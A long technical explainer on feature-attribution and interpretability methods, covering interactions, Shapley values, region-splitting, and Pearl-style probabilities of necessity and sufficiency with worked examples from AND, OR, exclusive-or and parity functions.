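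In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) combine all the settings into one number. They take each example's individual conditional expectation curve, subtract the curve's own mean, and add up the squared distances between these centred curves and their average. They prove that the total depends only on interactions. Centring is necessary because the original curves also differ in height. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, for instance, x₃ moves the whole curve for x₁ up or down without changing its shape. Taking the difference between two settings also removes these differences in height.

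For this reason, the test does not work with effects measured from each example's own value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure individual effects this way, by subtracting the output without any intervention. Suppose f = a + b and a is uniform between 0 and 10. Setting a to 3 changes the output by 3 minus the example's original a, so the effects range from −7 to 3. Their standard deviation is 2.89, even though a and b do not interact. The effects can also have no spread when the inputs do interact. With exclusive-or, for example, setting x₁ to 1 changes nothing if x₁ is already 1 in every example.

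The choice between probabilities and log odds also affects how much a feature's effect varies across examples. In a logistic regression, a given switch has the same effect on the log odds in every example, but its effect on the probability varies. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but one of 0.982 only to 0.998. An analyst who finds a spread in the effects on probability should repeat the calculation with log odds before looking for a more interesting interaction.

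An older measure, the H-statistic, is the share of the prediction's variance that remains after subtracting two average curves, one for the input and one for all the other inputs together. It equals 1 for exclusive-or. Herbinger and colleagues point out that nobody has established which values count as high. In one of their simulations, an irrelevant input had a value above 0.

### Whether the spread reflects more than noise

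The spread is a real property of the network, but it may not reflect real differences in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, includes a model in which the predicted risk rises sharply between two types of chest pain for some patients but not for others. It warns that such differences can come from noise, overfitting or limited data. According to *RHALE* (2023), a paper on measuring how effects vary, individual curves have the same weakness as their average when inputs are correlated. Some of the spread may come from combinations of inputs that never occur.

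Herbinger and colleagues propose a procedure called PINT to separate learned interactions from noise:

1. Measure the spread of each input's centred curves in the trained model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the examples, which destroys any relation between inputs and outcome but leaves the correlations among the inputs intact.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled data and measure the spread again.
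4. Repeat this 100 times or more, and keep the inputs whose original spread exceeds 95% of the shuffled results.

On a function in which x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂, PINT almost always selected x₁ and x₂ and never selected x₃ or an irrelevant fourth input. In a separate simulation with 1,000 repetitions, it selected inputs about 5% of the time, as intended, when the outcome was pure noise.

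These results come from support vector machines, which train quickly on a few hundred examples, but training a large network 100 times is rarely practical. The procedure also has no general guarantee, because shuffling represents only one way for inputs not to interact. The error rate can exceed 5% when inputs are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true relation.

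### Setting two inputs together

The spread shows that an input interacts with something, but not with what. To test a particular pair, the analyst sets both inputs at once and computes

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For exclusive-or, this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is the effect of x₁ when x₂ is 1 (−1) minus its effect when x₂ is 0 (+1). The result is always 0 for a function that adds separate contributions from the two inputs.

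With f = ab, moving a from 2 to 3 and b from −5 to 5 gives an interaction of 1 × 10 = 10. The interaction depends only on the sizes of the two steps, so shifting the range of b cannot hide it the way it hid the average effect.

When the network has other inputs, the analyst can keep them at one example's values or average the interaction over many examples. Averaging can again make positive and negative values cancel. For example, the parity of three bits equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is −2 if x₃ is 0 and +2 if x₃ is 1. If x₃ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of the other bits, the average is 0. The spread across examples again reveals the interaction, and here it also shows that a third input is involved.

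The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and testing them all on one example takes about 308,000 runs of the network. Analysts therefore usually test pairs of larger units, such as patches or words, or only the inputs whose individual effects vary most.

### Interactions among larger sets

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, extend the calculation to sets of any size. They use the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For one example and a baseline, let f(T) be the output when the inputs in the set T keep the example's values and all the others take their baseline values. The interaction of a set S is

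w(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T) over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For two inputs, this is the formula above. The next table gives the interactions for exclusive-or and three-bit parity when every bit is 1 and the baseline is all zeros.

| Set | Exclusive-or | Three-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Each single bit | 1 | 1 |
| Each pair | −2 | −2 |
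| All three bits | | 4 |
| Sum over all sets | 0 | 1 |

The sums equal the outputs, 0 for exclusive-or and 1 for parity. Ren and colleagues prove that this also works for every masked version of the example. When only the inputs in S keep their values, the output equals the sum of w over all subsets of S. An example with n inputs has 2ⁿ masked versions, and the interactions reproduce the output for each one.

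The identity holds for every function, whatever goes on inside it, so their guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the network's reasoning is weaker than it sounds. They compared their method with others by its error on masked inputs. Their method's errors were around 10⁻¹¹ or smaller on two of the three data sets, which confirms only that the program did the arithmetic correctly.

In principle all 2ⁿ interactions could be large, but most were close to zero in the networks they tested, which handled text, images and tables of data. For most of these networks, between 10 and 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", one interaction was among the words "take", "it" and "easy", which mean "calm down" only when they appear together. The method also helped to explain errors. In a network that judged whether sentences were grammatical,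 the correct phrase "she was" counted against one sentence.

Three facts limit the use of this finding:

- **Cost.** An exact calculation needs 1,024 runs for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30. Sparsity shortens the final explanation but not the calculation, because the analyst does not know in advance which interactions are large. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from efficient.
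- **Baseline.** In the exclusive-or example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) removes the interaction entirely. The first bit then already has its baseline value, and the second receives −1. Ren and colleagues adjusted the baseline values slightly to make the interactions sparser, so some of the sparsity is a product of their choice.
- **Training.** They compared pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their starting weights. On a scale where 1 means identical interactions, the pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.38 on three data sets. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the scores to between 0.47 and 0.63. Many interactions therefore belong to one trained network, not to the task.

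### Splitting the examples into regions

A list of interactions may be exact but hard to use. Knowing when an input raises the output and when it lowers it is often more helpful. For exclusive-or, x₁ has an effect of +1 when x₂ is 0 and −1 when x₂ is 1. If we group the examples by x₂, the average effect of x₁ in each group is also its effect on every example in that group.

Herbinger and colleagues developed a method, GADGET, that searches for such groups. For every candidate input and cut-off value, it divides the examples in two and measures how far the centred curves lie from the average curve of their own group. It keeps the division that leaves the least spread, then repeats the search within each group until further divisions bring little improvement.

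They tested GADGET on a variant of the earlier simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. The outcome rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ when x₃ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise, with x₃ itself and some noise added. They trained a network with 10 hidden units on 500 examples. The average curve for x₁ was nearly flat. GADGET split the examples at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly at the true boundary of 0, and this single split removed 98.6% of the spread in the effect of x₁.

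A random forest was trained on real data to predict how many bicycles people would rent each hour. On working days the predictions peaked at rush hours and dipped around midday and in the afternoon, while on other days the pattern reversed. The average curve for the hour of the day mixed the two patterns. Separating working days from other days removed 88% of the spread for these two inputs.

Another of their examples shows why this matters for fairness. They trained a support vector machine on 3,373 defendants to reproduce high or low risk categories derived from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age and then by number of previous crimes. The difference was larger among people over 32 with more previous crimes and among younger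 people with fewer. An audit of only the average effect of ethnicity would have missed these larger differences. The result applies to their model, though, not to COMPAS itself.

Dividing the examples into regions works well when an interaction switches at a threshold. It works less well for f = ab, where raising a by one unit changes the output by b. If b ranges from −5 to 5, dividing the examples at b = 0 gives average effects of −2.5 and +2.5. This division accounts for 75% of the variance in the effects, but they still differ within each half, and no finite number of divisions would make them equal within every region.

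The search can also miss an interaction because it makes one division at a time. In three-bit parity with fair, independent bits, x₁ has an effect of +1 when x₂ and x₃ agree and −1 when they differ. Dividing the examples by x₂ or x₃ alone leaves both groups with an average effect of 0 and the same spread as before. A program that stops when a division brings no improvement would therefore stop at once, although dividing by x₂ and then by x₃ would remove the spread.

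Correlated inputs cause further errors. When Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation 30 times with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₃, GADGET first divided the network's examples by the wrong input in 30% of the repetitions. It never did this when they replaced the full curves with accumulated local effects, which use only small changes near each example's own value and so avoid most unrealistic combinations. At correlations up to 0.7, both versions always chose the right input.

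### What Shapley values do with interactions

Ren and colleagues restate a known theorem that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs in it, and that an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. In the exclusive-or example with both bits equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, each bit has an effect of 1 alone and receives half of the interaction of −2, so its Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0. Cancellation can therefore hide an input even in the score for a single example.

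Splitting each interaction equally among its inputs also makes interactions look smaller. In the simulation with slopes of +3 and −3, the slopes of the Shapley values for x₁ were half as steep, because x₃ received the other half of the interaction. An interaction among four inputs adds a quarter of its size to each input's Shapley value. When Herbinger and colleagues searched for regions in a model with interactions among up to four inputs, the version based on Shapley values went beyond the first division in about 10% of repetitions, compared with about 90% for versions based on other effects. Recalculating the Shapley values within each region solved the problem but took more computation.

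Even when nothing cancels, one number per input cannot show whether an effect depends on the other inputs. With a baseline of (2, 2), the Shapley values of f = ab at (3, 5) are 3.5 and 7.5. The additive function

g = 4 + 3.5(a − 2) + 2.5(b − 2)

has the same output of 15 there and the same Shapley values. But resetting a to 2 lowers g by 3.5 and ab by 5. Someone who wants to predict the result of a change needs to know which function it is, and the scores are identical.

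One response is to score pairs of inputs as well. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible sets of other inputs that keep their values. For three-bit parity with every bit equal to 1, a pair's interaction is −2 when the third bit is at its baseline and +2 when it is not, so the index is 0. The Shapley–Taylor index scores sets of inputs up to a chosen size and divides larger interactions among the sets of that size. If that size is two, each bit receives 1 and each pair receives −2 + 4/3 = −2/3. These scores add up to the output of 1, but they do not show that all three bits interact.

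### What follows from a score of zero

People often discard an input or declare it harmless because its score is zero. Raskutti and colleagues argue that doing so is safe only if the score matches the kind of irrelevance that matters. They define two statistical kinds in addition to the functional and causal kinds described earlier. An input is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other inputs are known.

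The table applies these definitions to x₁ in three cases based on their examples. In each case, the network has learned the equation that produces the outcome. The average effect is that of switching x₁ from 0 to 1 with x₂ held fixed.

| | Exclusive-or of two fair, independent bits | (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ | x₂ alone, where x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
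| Functional | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |

The two zeros in the first row have opposite meanings. The network uses x₁ in every prediction for exclusive-or but never uses it in the third case, where changing the real x₁ would still change the outcome through x₂. Measuring the spread of the individual effects distinguishes the two cases, because the effects are +1 and −1 for exclusive-or and always 0 in the third case.

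The causal entry for exclusive-or is correct under the definition by Raskutti and colleagues, which compares the distribution of the outcome under different interventions. Whether x₁ is set to 0 or 1, the outcome is 1 in half of cases. An input can therefore be causally irrelevant in this sense and still change the outcome for every individual. However, their classification of the simulated data contradicts this definition by listing the inputs of an exclusive-or function as causally relevant. A definition based on individual effects would support that label.

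Many methods give a score of 0 to any input that the function never depends on. Such an input's average effect is 0 at every setting, and so is its score from integrated gradients. Raskutti and colleagues stress that an input the function does depend on can also score 0 when a method averages positive and negative contributions, as happens to a in the function ab when b is centred on zero.

A zero average effect does not even guarantee a Shapley value of zero. Take exclusive-or with both bits equal to 1, and this time draw the unfixed bits from their usual distribution. The expected output is 1/2 when at most one bit is fixed, and 0 when both are. Each bit therefore has a Shapley value of −1/4, although its average effect is 0. Raskutti and colleagues prove that an input's Shapley value is zero if intervening on it makes no difference no matter which other inputs are also fixed, a much stronger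 condition than a zero average effect.

They also ran simulations with 18 inputs, of which 12 were irrelevant. In one, the outcome was a sum of three products of two inputs each, and in another it was a sum of three exclusive-or functions. Several methods missed the six relevant inputs:

- Correlation with the outcome missed them because it detects only linear relations between one input and the outcome.
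- Retraining without an input should have revealed a loss of accuracy, but the retrained models had not learned the interactions well enough.
- MinSHAP, which scores an input by its smallest contribution to any set of other inputs, gave every input a zero, because an input contributes nothing without its partner.

A method based on the variation of the average curve did well in both simulations, even though the true average curves are flat. Sampling error probably explains this. Raskutti and colleagues used the true function instead of a trained model, so the 12 irrelevant inputs had exactly flat curves. In a sample of 500 examples, the mean of a relevant input's partner is close to 0 but not exactly 0, which gives the relevant input's curve a slight slope. They measured the share of total importance that went to irrelevant inputs, so even a slight slope in a relevant input's curve counted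 as success. In a trained network, the irrelevant inputs would have slight slopes too.

A feature can also score zero because other features carry the same information. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour from 300 molecular measurements, and MinSHAP gave all 300 a score of zero. The forest performed much better than chance on tumours outside its training data, so the measurements cannot all be useless. They are highly correlated, so other measurements can usually replace any single one. Discarding one would probably do little harm, but the zero scores do not justify discarding them all.

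## Testing whether a feature is necessary or sufficient

Inputs that can replace one another, like the tumour measurements, need a different kind of test. Two functions of two bits illustrate this. AND equals 1 only if both bits are 1, while OR equals 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output under do(x₁ = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
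| Mean output under do(x₁ = 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average causal effect of switching x₁ from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output at (1, 1) when x₁ is switched off | 1 | 0 |

The average effect of x₁ is the same for AND and OR because changing x₁ changes the output in half of the cases for each function, when x₂ is 1 for AND and when x₂ is 0 for OR. The individual effects at (1, 1) distinguish the functions, but both inputs of OR have an effect of zero there, even though the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

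The interventional expectation under do(x₁ = 1) also distinguishes the functions. It is 1 for OR, which means that x₁ = 1 produces the output whatever x₂ is. Subtracting a baseline removes this information. With do(x₁ = 0) as the baseline, the difference is 1/2 for both functions. With the uniform baseline (1/4 for AND and 3/4 for OR), it is 1/4 for both. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature guarantees an output should therefore report the expectations as well as their difference.

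### Pearl's three probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that separate these cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state them for a cause and an effect that are each either present or absent:

- The **probability of necessity** is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both are present.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that both are absent.
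- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is the probability, over all cases, that the effect would be present with the cause and absent without it.

For OR, x₁ and the output are both 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1). Switching x₁ off changes the output only at (1, 0), so the probability of necessity is 1/2. x₁ and the output are both 0 only at (0, 0), where switching x₁ on changes the output, so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

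| Probability for x₁ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sufficiency | 1/2 | 1 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third probability is a weighted sum of the other two. Its weights are the probability that cause and effect are both present and the probability that both are absent. For AND, this gives 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

### Bounds from data and exact values from a network

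Real-world data usually give only a range for these probabilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Suppose a trial finds an outcome in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. The treatment may have caused the outcome in 20% of patients and made no difference to the rest. Or it may have caused the outcome in 60% and prevented it in 40%. Both accounts fit the trial, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6.

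Combining a trial with records of what people chose can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl use a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug as an example. In the trial, 1.6% of patients who received the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those who didn't. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of users died, compared with 2.8% of non-users.

If nobody had taken the drug, 1.4% of patients would have died, compared with 1.5% of the group that chose whether to take it. The difference of 0.1 percentage points equals the share of that group who took the drug and died, so all of those patients would have survived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, although one might estimate it as (1.6 − 1.4)/1.6 = 0.125 from the trial alone. The probability of sufficiency could still be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.031. The example is contrived, but it shows why neither source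 of data is enough on its own.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens these bounds using whatever part of the causal graph the analyst knows. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for causes and effects with more than two values.

If the other inputs keep their values, running a network twice per example gives the exact probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. These probabilities depend on the input distribution, so the analyst must state it. For x₁ OR x₂, the probability of necessity for x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 if x₂ equals 1 in 90% of examples instead of 50%.

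The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency also depend on how the inputs are correlated. If the two bits always agree in the data, the probability of necessity is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, and the probability of sufficiency is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. The average effect is still 1/2 for both. It is computed over every example, whereas the other two are computed only over examples with a particular value of x₁, so they depend on which values of x₂ occur with it.

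These definitions also require an output that is either present or absent, so if a network outputs a probability, the analyst has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01.

### The average effect as a difference between two probabilities

If the output is always 0 or 1, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 has an individual effect of +1, 0 or −1. The mean of these effects is the share of +1s minus the share of −1s:

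average causal effect = P(output changes from 0 to 1) − P(output changes from 1 to 0)

The first term is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The second is the probability of the reverse effect, in which the feature prevents the output. The second term is 0 for AND and OR, so the average effect equals the first term, 1/2. For exclusive-or, both terms are 1/2, so the average effect is 0.

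The second term is zero if switching the feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0 in any example that can occur, a condition called monotonicity. Tian and Pearl prove that a trial alone then determines the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Without monotonicity, the average effect is only a lower bound on that probability.

For a network, the analyst can count the reversals directly. The mean absolute individual effect is the sum of the two terms, so the first term is half the sum of the mean absolute individual effect and the average effect. For exclusive-or, this is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Finding no reversals in a sample does not prove that none exist, but a proof is possible for some networks, such as those whose weights are all non-negative and whose activation functions are all non-decreasing.

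### Testing a set of inputs

Testing one input at a time cannot reveal that both bits of OR matter at (1, 1). The remedy is to test sets of inputs. For one example and one set:

1. To test sufficiency, hold the set at its observed values, draw new values for the other inputs many times, and record how often the original output remains.
2. To test necessity, draw new values for the set, hold the other inputs, and record how often the output changes.

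The next table gives the results at (1, 1) when the new values are fair, independent bits.

| Set | AND: sufficiency | AND: necessity | OR: sufficiency | OR: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The pair's necessity is below 1 because some draws reproduce the original output. If the analyst always switches both bits off instead of drawing their values, the necessity is 1 for both functions.

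The tests for sufficiency and necessity use the same runs. Holding x₁ fixed and resampling x₂ tests both the sufficiency of x₁ and the necessity of x₂. If both tests draw new values from the same distribution, the sufficiency of a set of inputs and the necessity of all the remaining inputs therefore add up to 1.

This version of sufficiency differs from Pearl's because it counts outputs that would have occurred anyway. Suppose the output is simply x₂. At (1, 1), holding x₁ fixed and resampling x₂ preserves the output half the time, so x₁ gets a score of 1/2. Pearl's probability of sufficiency is 0, because switching x₁ on never produces the output. Resampling every input is a useful check. Here it also preserves the output half the time, so holding x₁ fixed adds nothing. Similarly, if a lender approves 95% of applicants, resampling every input preserves an approval 95% of the time, so even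 the empty set of features counts as sufficient at a threshold of 90%.

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) applies the test to a region of the input space, such as all patients over 60, instead of one example. Its score is how often the output falls in the specified range when the selected features come from examples inside the region and the other features come from the whole evaluation set. Because the score is a frequency, it should also be compared with the base rate.

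### Minimal sets and the cost of finding them

A sufficient set is more informative if it contains no superfluous features. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Switching off any single bit leaves the output at 1, so all three individual effects are 0. The minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, and the minimal sets that change the output when switched off are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

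Each set in the second pair overlaps both sets in the first. This is always true when sufficiency means that the output stays the same for *every* value of the other inputs. If a set did not overlap some sufficient set, changing its inputs would leave that sufficient set unchanged, so the output would stay the same.

A complete search over twenty features covers more than a million subsets, and testing each with 1,000 draws takes over a billion runs of the network. To reduce this number, programs start with small sets and skip any larger set that contains one they have already accepted.

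With a threshold below 100%, adding an input to the held set might reduce its sufficiency. Suppose the output is 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), resampling both bits preserves the output 3/4 of the time, but holding x₁ = 1 and resampling x₂ preserves it only half the time.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, developed a search of this kind called LENS. It goes through the candidates from smallest to largest, uses a binomial test to decide whether each exceeds the threshold, and reports all the minimal sufficient sets. They prove that the search finds all of these sets and no others if the probabilities are known exactly.

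They acknowledge that testing every set is impractical for images without first grouping the pixels into larger units. For spam emails, they reduced the text to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They argue that people could not use explanations with many parts anyway.

LENS also reports a "necessity", which differs from Pearl's and is the proportion of cases with the output in which at least one of the listed sets is present. For OR on fair bits, x₁ equals 1 in two of the three cases with an output of 1, so this measure gives 2/3, while Pearl's gives 1/2. If the output equals x₂, x₁ scores 1/2 on this measure and 0 on Pearl's. The LENS measure is useful for judging whether a list of explanations is complete, as with OR, where the sets {x₁} and {x₂} cover every case with an output of 1.

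Watson and colleagues compared LENS with two established methods:

- **SHAP.** On credit and spam data, they compared the one to nine features with the highest Shapley values against the best LENS set of the same size. The LENS sets were more sufficient at every size. This is almost inevitable, because they chose each LENS set for its sufficiency.
- **Anchors.** This method samples altered examples to find one set of conditions that preserves the prediction with a chosen probability. On 100 credit applications with a threshold of 90%, its set fell short in 14 cases, while the LENS sets never did. Anchors allows a 10% failure rate at the setting used, so 14 failures are not far from what it promises.

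In SHAP, a feature's Shapley value is the average increase in a set's sufficiency when the feature joins the set. For OR at (1, 1), sufficiency is 3/4 with nothing held and 1 with either bit held, so each bit's Shapley value is 1/8. For AND, each bit's value is 3/8. Shapley values are therefore nonzero for OR's redundant bits, but we can't tell from the values alone that either bit would be enough.

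### How the replacement values affect the result

The distribution of new values is part of the definition of both tests. For AND at (1, 1), holding x₁ fixed preserves the output half of the time if the analyst draws x₂ from all examples, but only 1/3 of the time if the analyst draws it from the examples with an output of 0, which are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Drawing from examples with the opposite output avoids the problem with the lender, because the empty set of held features then scores 0. Either choice can create unrealistic inputs.

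Using a single fixed replacement reduces the computation needed for the search but makes "sufficient" a weaker claim. Watson and colleagues examined a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. They replaced words with "plate" and found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive prediction. Replacing any one of the three made the prediction negative, so they behave like the inputs of an AND function.

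Another sentence, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", received a negative prediction. The word "choose" was enough for this prediction when a placeholder replaced all the other words. But replacing only "even" made the prediction positive, with "choose" still in place. So "choose" was sufficient when surrounded by placeholders, but not in every context.

Necessity is similarly ambiguous. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes a score by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues that is based on a search for examples with a different output, where only one feature is allowed to change. The search tests whether *some* value of that feature would change the output, whereas resampling measures how often typical values do. If only an extreme income would reverse a decision, the search may find it, but resampling will give income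 a necessity close to zero.

### Estimating the probabilities without rerunning the network

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) applies Pearl's definitions to algorithms for which only past inputs and decisions are available. Its system, LEWIS, also uses a causal graph of the real features, so a change in one feature can affect the others. For one approved applicant, LEWIS gave credit history a necessity of 53%, meaning that a worse history would have had a 53% chance of leading to rejection.

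Without further assumptions, LEWIS can only bound its scores. It can compute them exactly if monotonicity holds and the graph shows which common causes the analyst must adjust for. The formula for the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency is then an average causal effect, so it can miss effects that cancel in the average.

To test how sensitive the estimates are to the monotonicity assumption, Galhotra and colleagues simulated credit data in which age had a non-monotonic effect. They measured violations as the share of positive decisions at the lower feature value that would have been negative at the higher value. When this share was below 0.25, the estimates differed from the true scores by less than 5%. For exclusive-or on fair bits, the share is 1, and the formula gives a joint probability of 0 instead of 1/2.

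LEWIS took 7.5 seconds to score all 14 features in an income dataset with 48,000 rows. Its estimates are useful when nobody can run the algorithm, or when the analyst wants to include effects that pass through other features. When the analyst can run the network and holds the other inputs fixed, direct counts are exact and require neither a causal graph nor monotonicity.

Du, Sun and Du (2023), in *Causality-Based Feature Importance Quantifying Methods*, trained convolutional networks to recognise dogs among 11 kinds of animal and tested them on 600 dog pictures with one feature visible or covered. They calculated bounds on the feature's importance, although they could have counted the outcomes directly.

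| Covered feature | Dogs recognised, visible → covered | Bounds for necessity | Bounds for sufficiency | Bounds for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 84% → 75% | 0.107–0.30 | 0.36–1 | 0.09–0.25 |
| Eyes | 81% → 62.5% | 0.228–0.463 | 0.493–1 | 0.185–0.375 |
| Mouth | 77.5% → 69% | 0.110–0.4 | 0.274–1 | 0.085–0.31 |

They conclude that the eyes are the most important feature. The eyes had the largest average effect, but all three ranges in the last column overlap, so the bounds do not show that the eyes also have the highest joint probability. Running one trained network on both versions of each picture and counting how often its output changed would have given exact values for those pictures.

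Du and colleagues also say their table shows a violation of monotonicity, but average recognition rates cannot show this. They interpret the sufficiency score as a feature's importance for *generating* pictures of dogs. The experiment does not support this interpretation because it involved only recognition.

### Scores based on the size of the change

Counting changed predictions ignores how far the output moved. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, use the network's probability for a class instead. If p is the original probability, their two scores for a set are:

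- necessity = (p − probability after removing the set) / p
- sufficiency = probability after keeping only the set / p

If the original probability of a class is 0.8 and removing a region of the image reduces it to 0.2, the region's necessity is 0.75. If keeping only that region gives a probability of 0.6, its sufficiency is also 0.75. These scores are relative changes in one example's output, not Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The sufficiency can exceed 1 if the rest of the image lowered the probability of the class.

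SUNY calculates Shapley values from each score and draws two heatmaps. For a picture that a network classified as "dog-sled", it marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient. The heatmaps show degrees of necessity and sufficiency for particular replacements. In the strict sense, the two results cannot both be true, because if the dog were sufficient whatever else was in the picture, removing the sled could not change the prediction.

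Xuan and colleagues compared SUNY with seven other heatmap methods in two tests, one removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the other adding them first. The version of SUNY based on image regions had the best combined score in all six pairings of three networks and two datasets, but its lead was sometimes tiny. In one pairing it scored 0.7073, against 0.7059 for Grad-CAM, an older gradient method. In another, RISE, which masks random parts of the image, did better on the removal test. Xuan and colleagues give no margins of error for the SUNY results, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

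Testing only one example can also miss a feature that would matter in similar examples. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that equals 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), resetting any combination of the three inputs to 0 leaves the output at 0. Methods that compare these outputs therefore give every input a score of zero, although x₁ and x₂ affect the function and x₃ does not.

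Their method, FANS, therefore tests similar examples from the data in two stages. In its definitions, the cause is the act of perturbing a set of features, and the effect is a change in the prediction:

1. For sufficiency, select examples whose prediction stays the same when the *other* features are perturbed. Then perturb the set and count how often the prediction changes.
2. For necessity, select examples whose prediction changes when the set is perturbed. Then perturb the other features instead and count how often the prediction stays the same.
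3. Weight the two results by how common each starting situation is, and add them.

The formal definition uses the neighbourhood and the threshold for a "change" that maximise this sum. The program sets both by rules of thumb, so its score may be below the maximum.

FANS gave the best result on 11 of 12 measurements across three image datasets, although one lead was only 63.6 to 63.5. It came third on a graph dataset with known important features, which is a more direct test. Its recall there was 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the best method.

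Chen and colleagues also tested FANS on two other graph datasets, removing its sufficiency and necessity halves one at a time. Without the sufficiency half, keeping only the top-scoring features preserved predictions much less reliably. Without the necessity half, removing those features changed fewer predictions. These results support using both halves. However, the definitions suggest the opposite pattern, because the sufficiency half is the one that counts changes after perturbing the set.

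### Whether the two criteria agree

Some methods look for features that are both necessary and sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two criteria in a single search for a set of features. For time series, *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) compares the prediction after keeping only certain segments with the prediction after removing them. It defines sufficiency as the probability that keeping the segments preserves the prediction, given that removing them changes it, and necessity as the probability that removing them changes the prediction, given that keeping them preserves it.

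Suppose that keeping the segments preserves the prediction in 80 of 100 series, removing them changes it in 50, and both happen in 45. The sufficiency is 45/50 = 0.9, the necessity is 45/80 ≈ 0.56, and the joint probability is 0.45. Sufficiency is calculated only from the series in which removing the segments changes the prediction, so a high value does not mean that keeping them usually preserves it.

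Features can rank quite differently on necessity and sufficiency. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) studied language models' explanations of their own answers and ranked the three features cited in each answer by measured necessity and by measured sufficiency. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models when they recommended an advisor, and from 0.38 to 0.87 when they monitored prompts. These averages exclude answers in which all three features had the same score on either criterion.

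The order in which a model listed the features also matched the two criteria to different degrees. For advisor recommendations by Claude Sonnet 5, the correlation was 0.571 with necessity but 0.273 with sufficiency. For prompt monitoring, it was 0.573 with necessity and 0.698 with sufficiency. Evaluations of how well a model explains itself could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which criterion they use.

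### Sufficient reasons that need no probabilities

Logic-based methods offer a stronger guarantee. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for an output if no combination of values for the other inputs can change that output. The definition involves no distribution, threshold or sample. For OR at (1, 1), x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are each a sufficient reason on their own, while for AND at the same input, only the two values together are sufficient.

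A program can find one minimal sufficient reason by starting with all inputs fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, a logic solver searches for values of the released inputs that change the output. If it finds any, the program fixes the most recently released input again. This takes one check per input, because adding inputs to a sufficient reason cannot make it insufficient.

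The order of release affects which reason the program finds. In the earlier example, where the output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1, releasing x₁ first gives {x₃}, and releasing x₃ first gives {x₁, x₂}.

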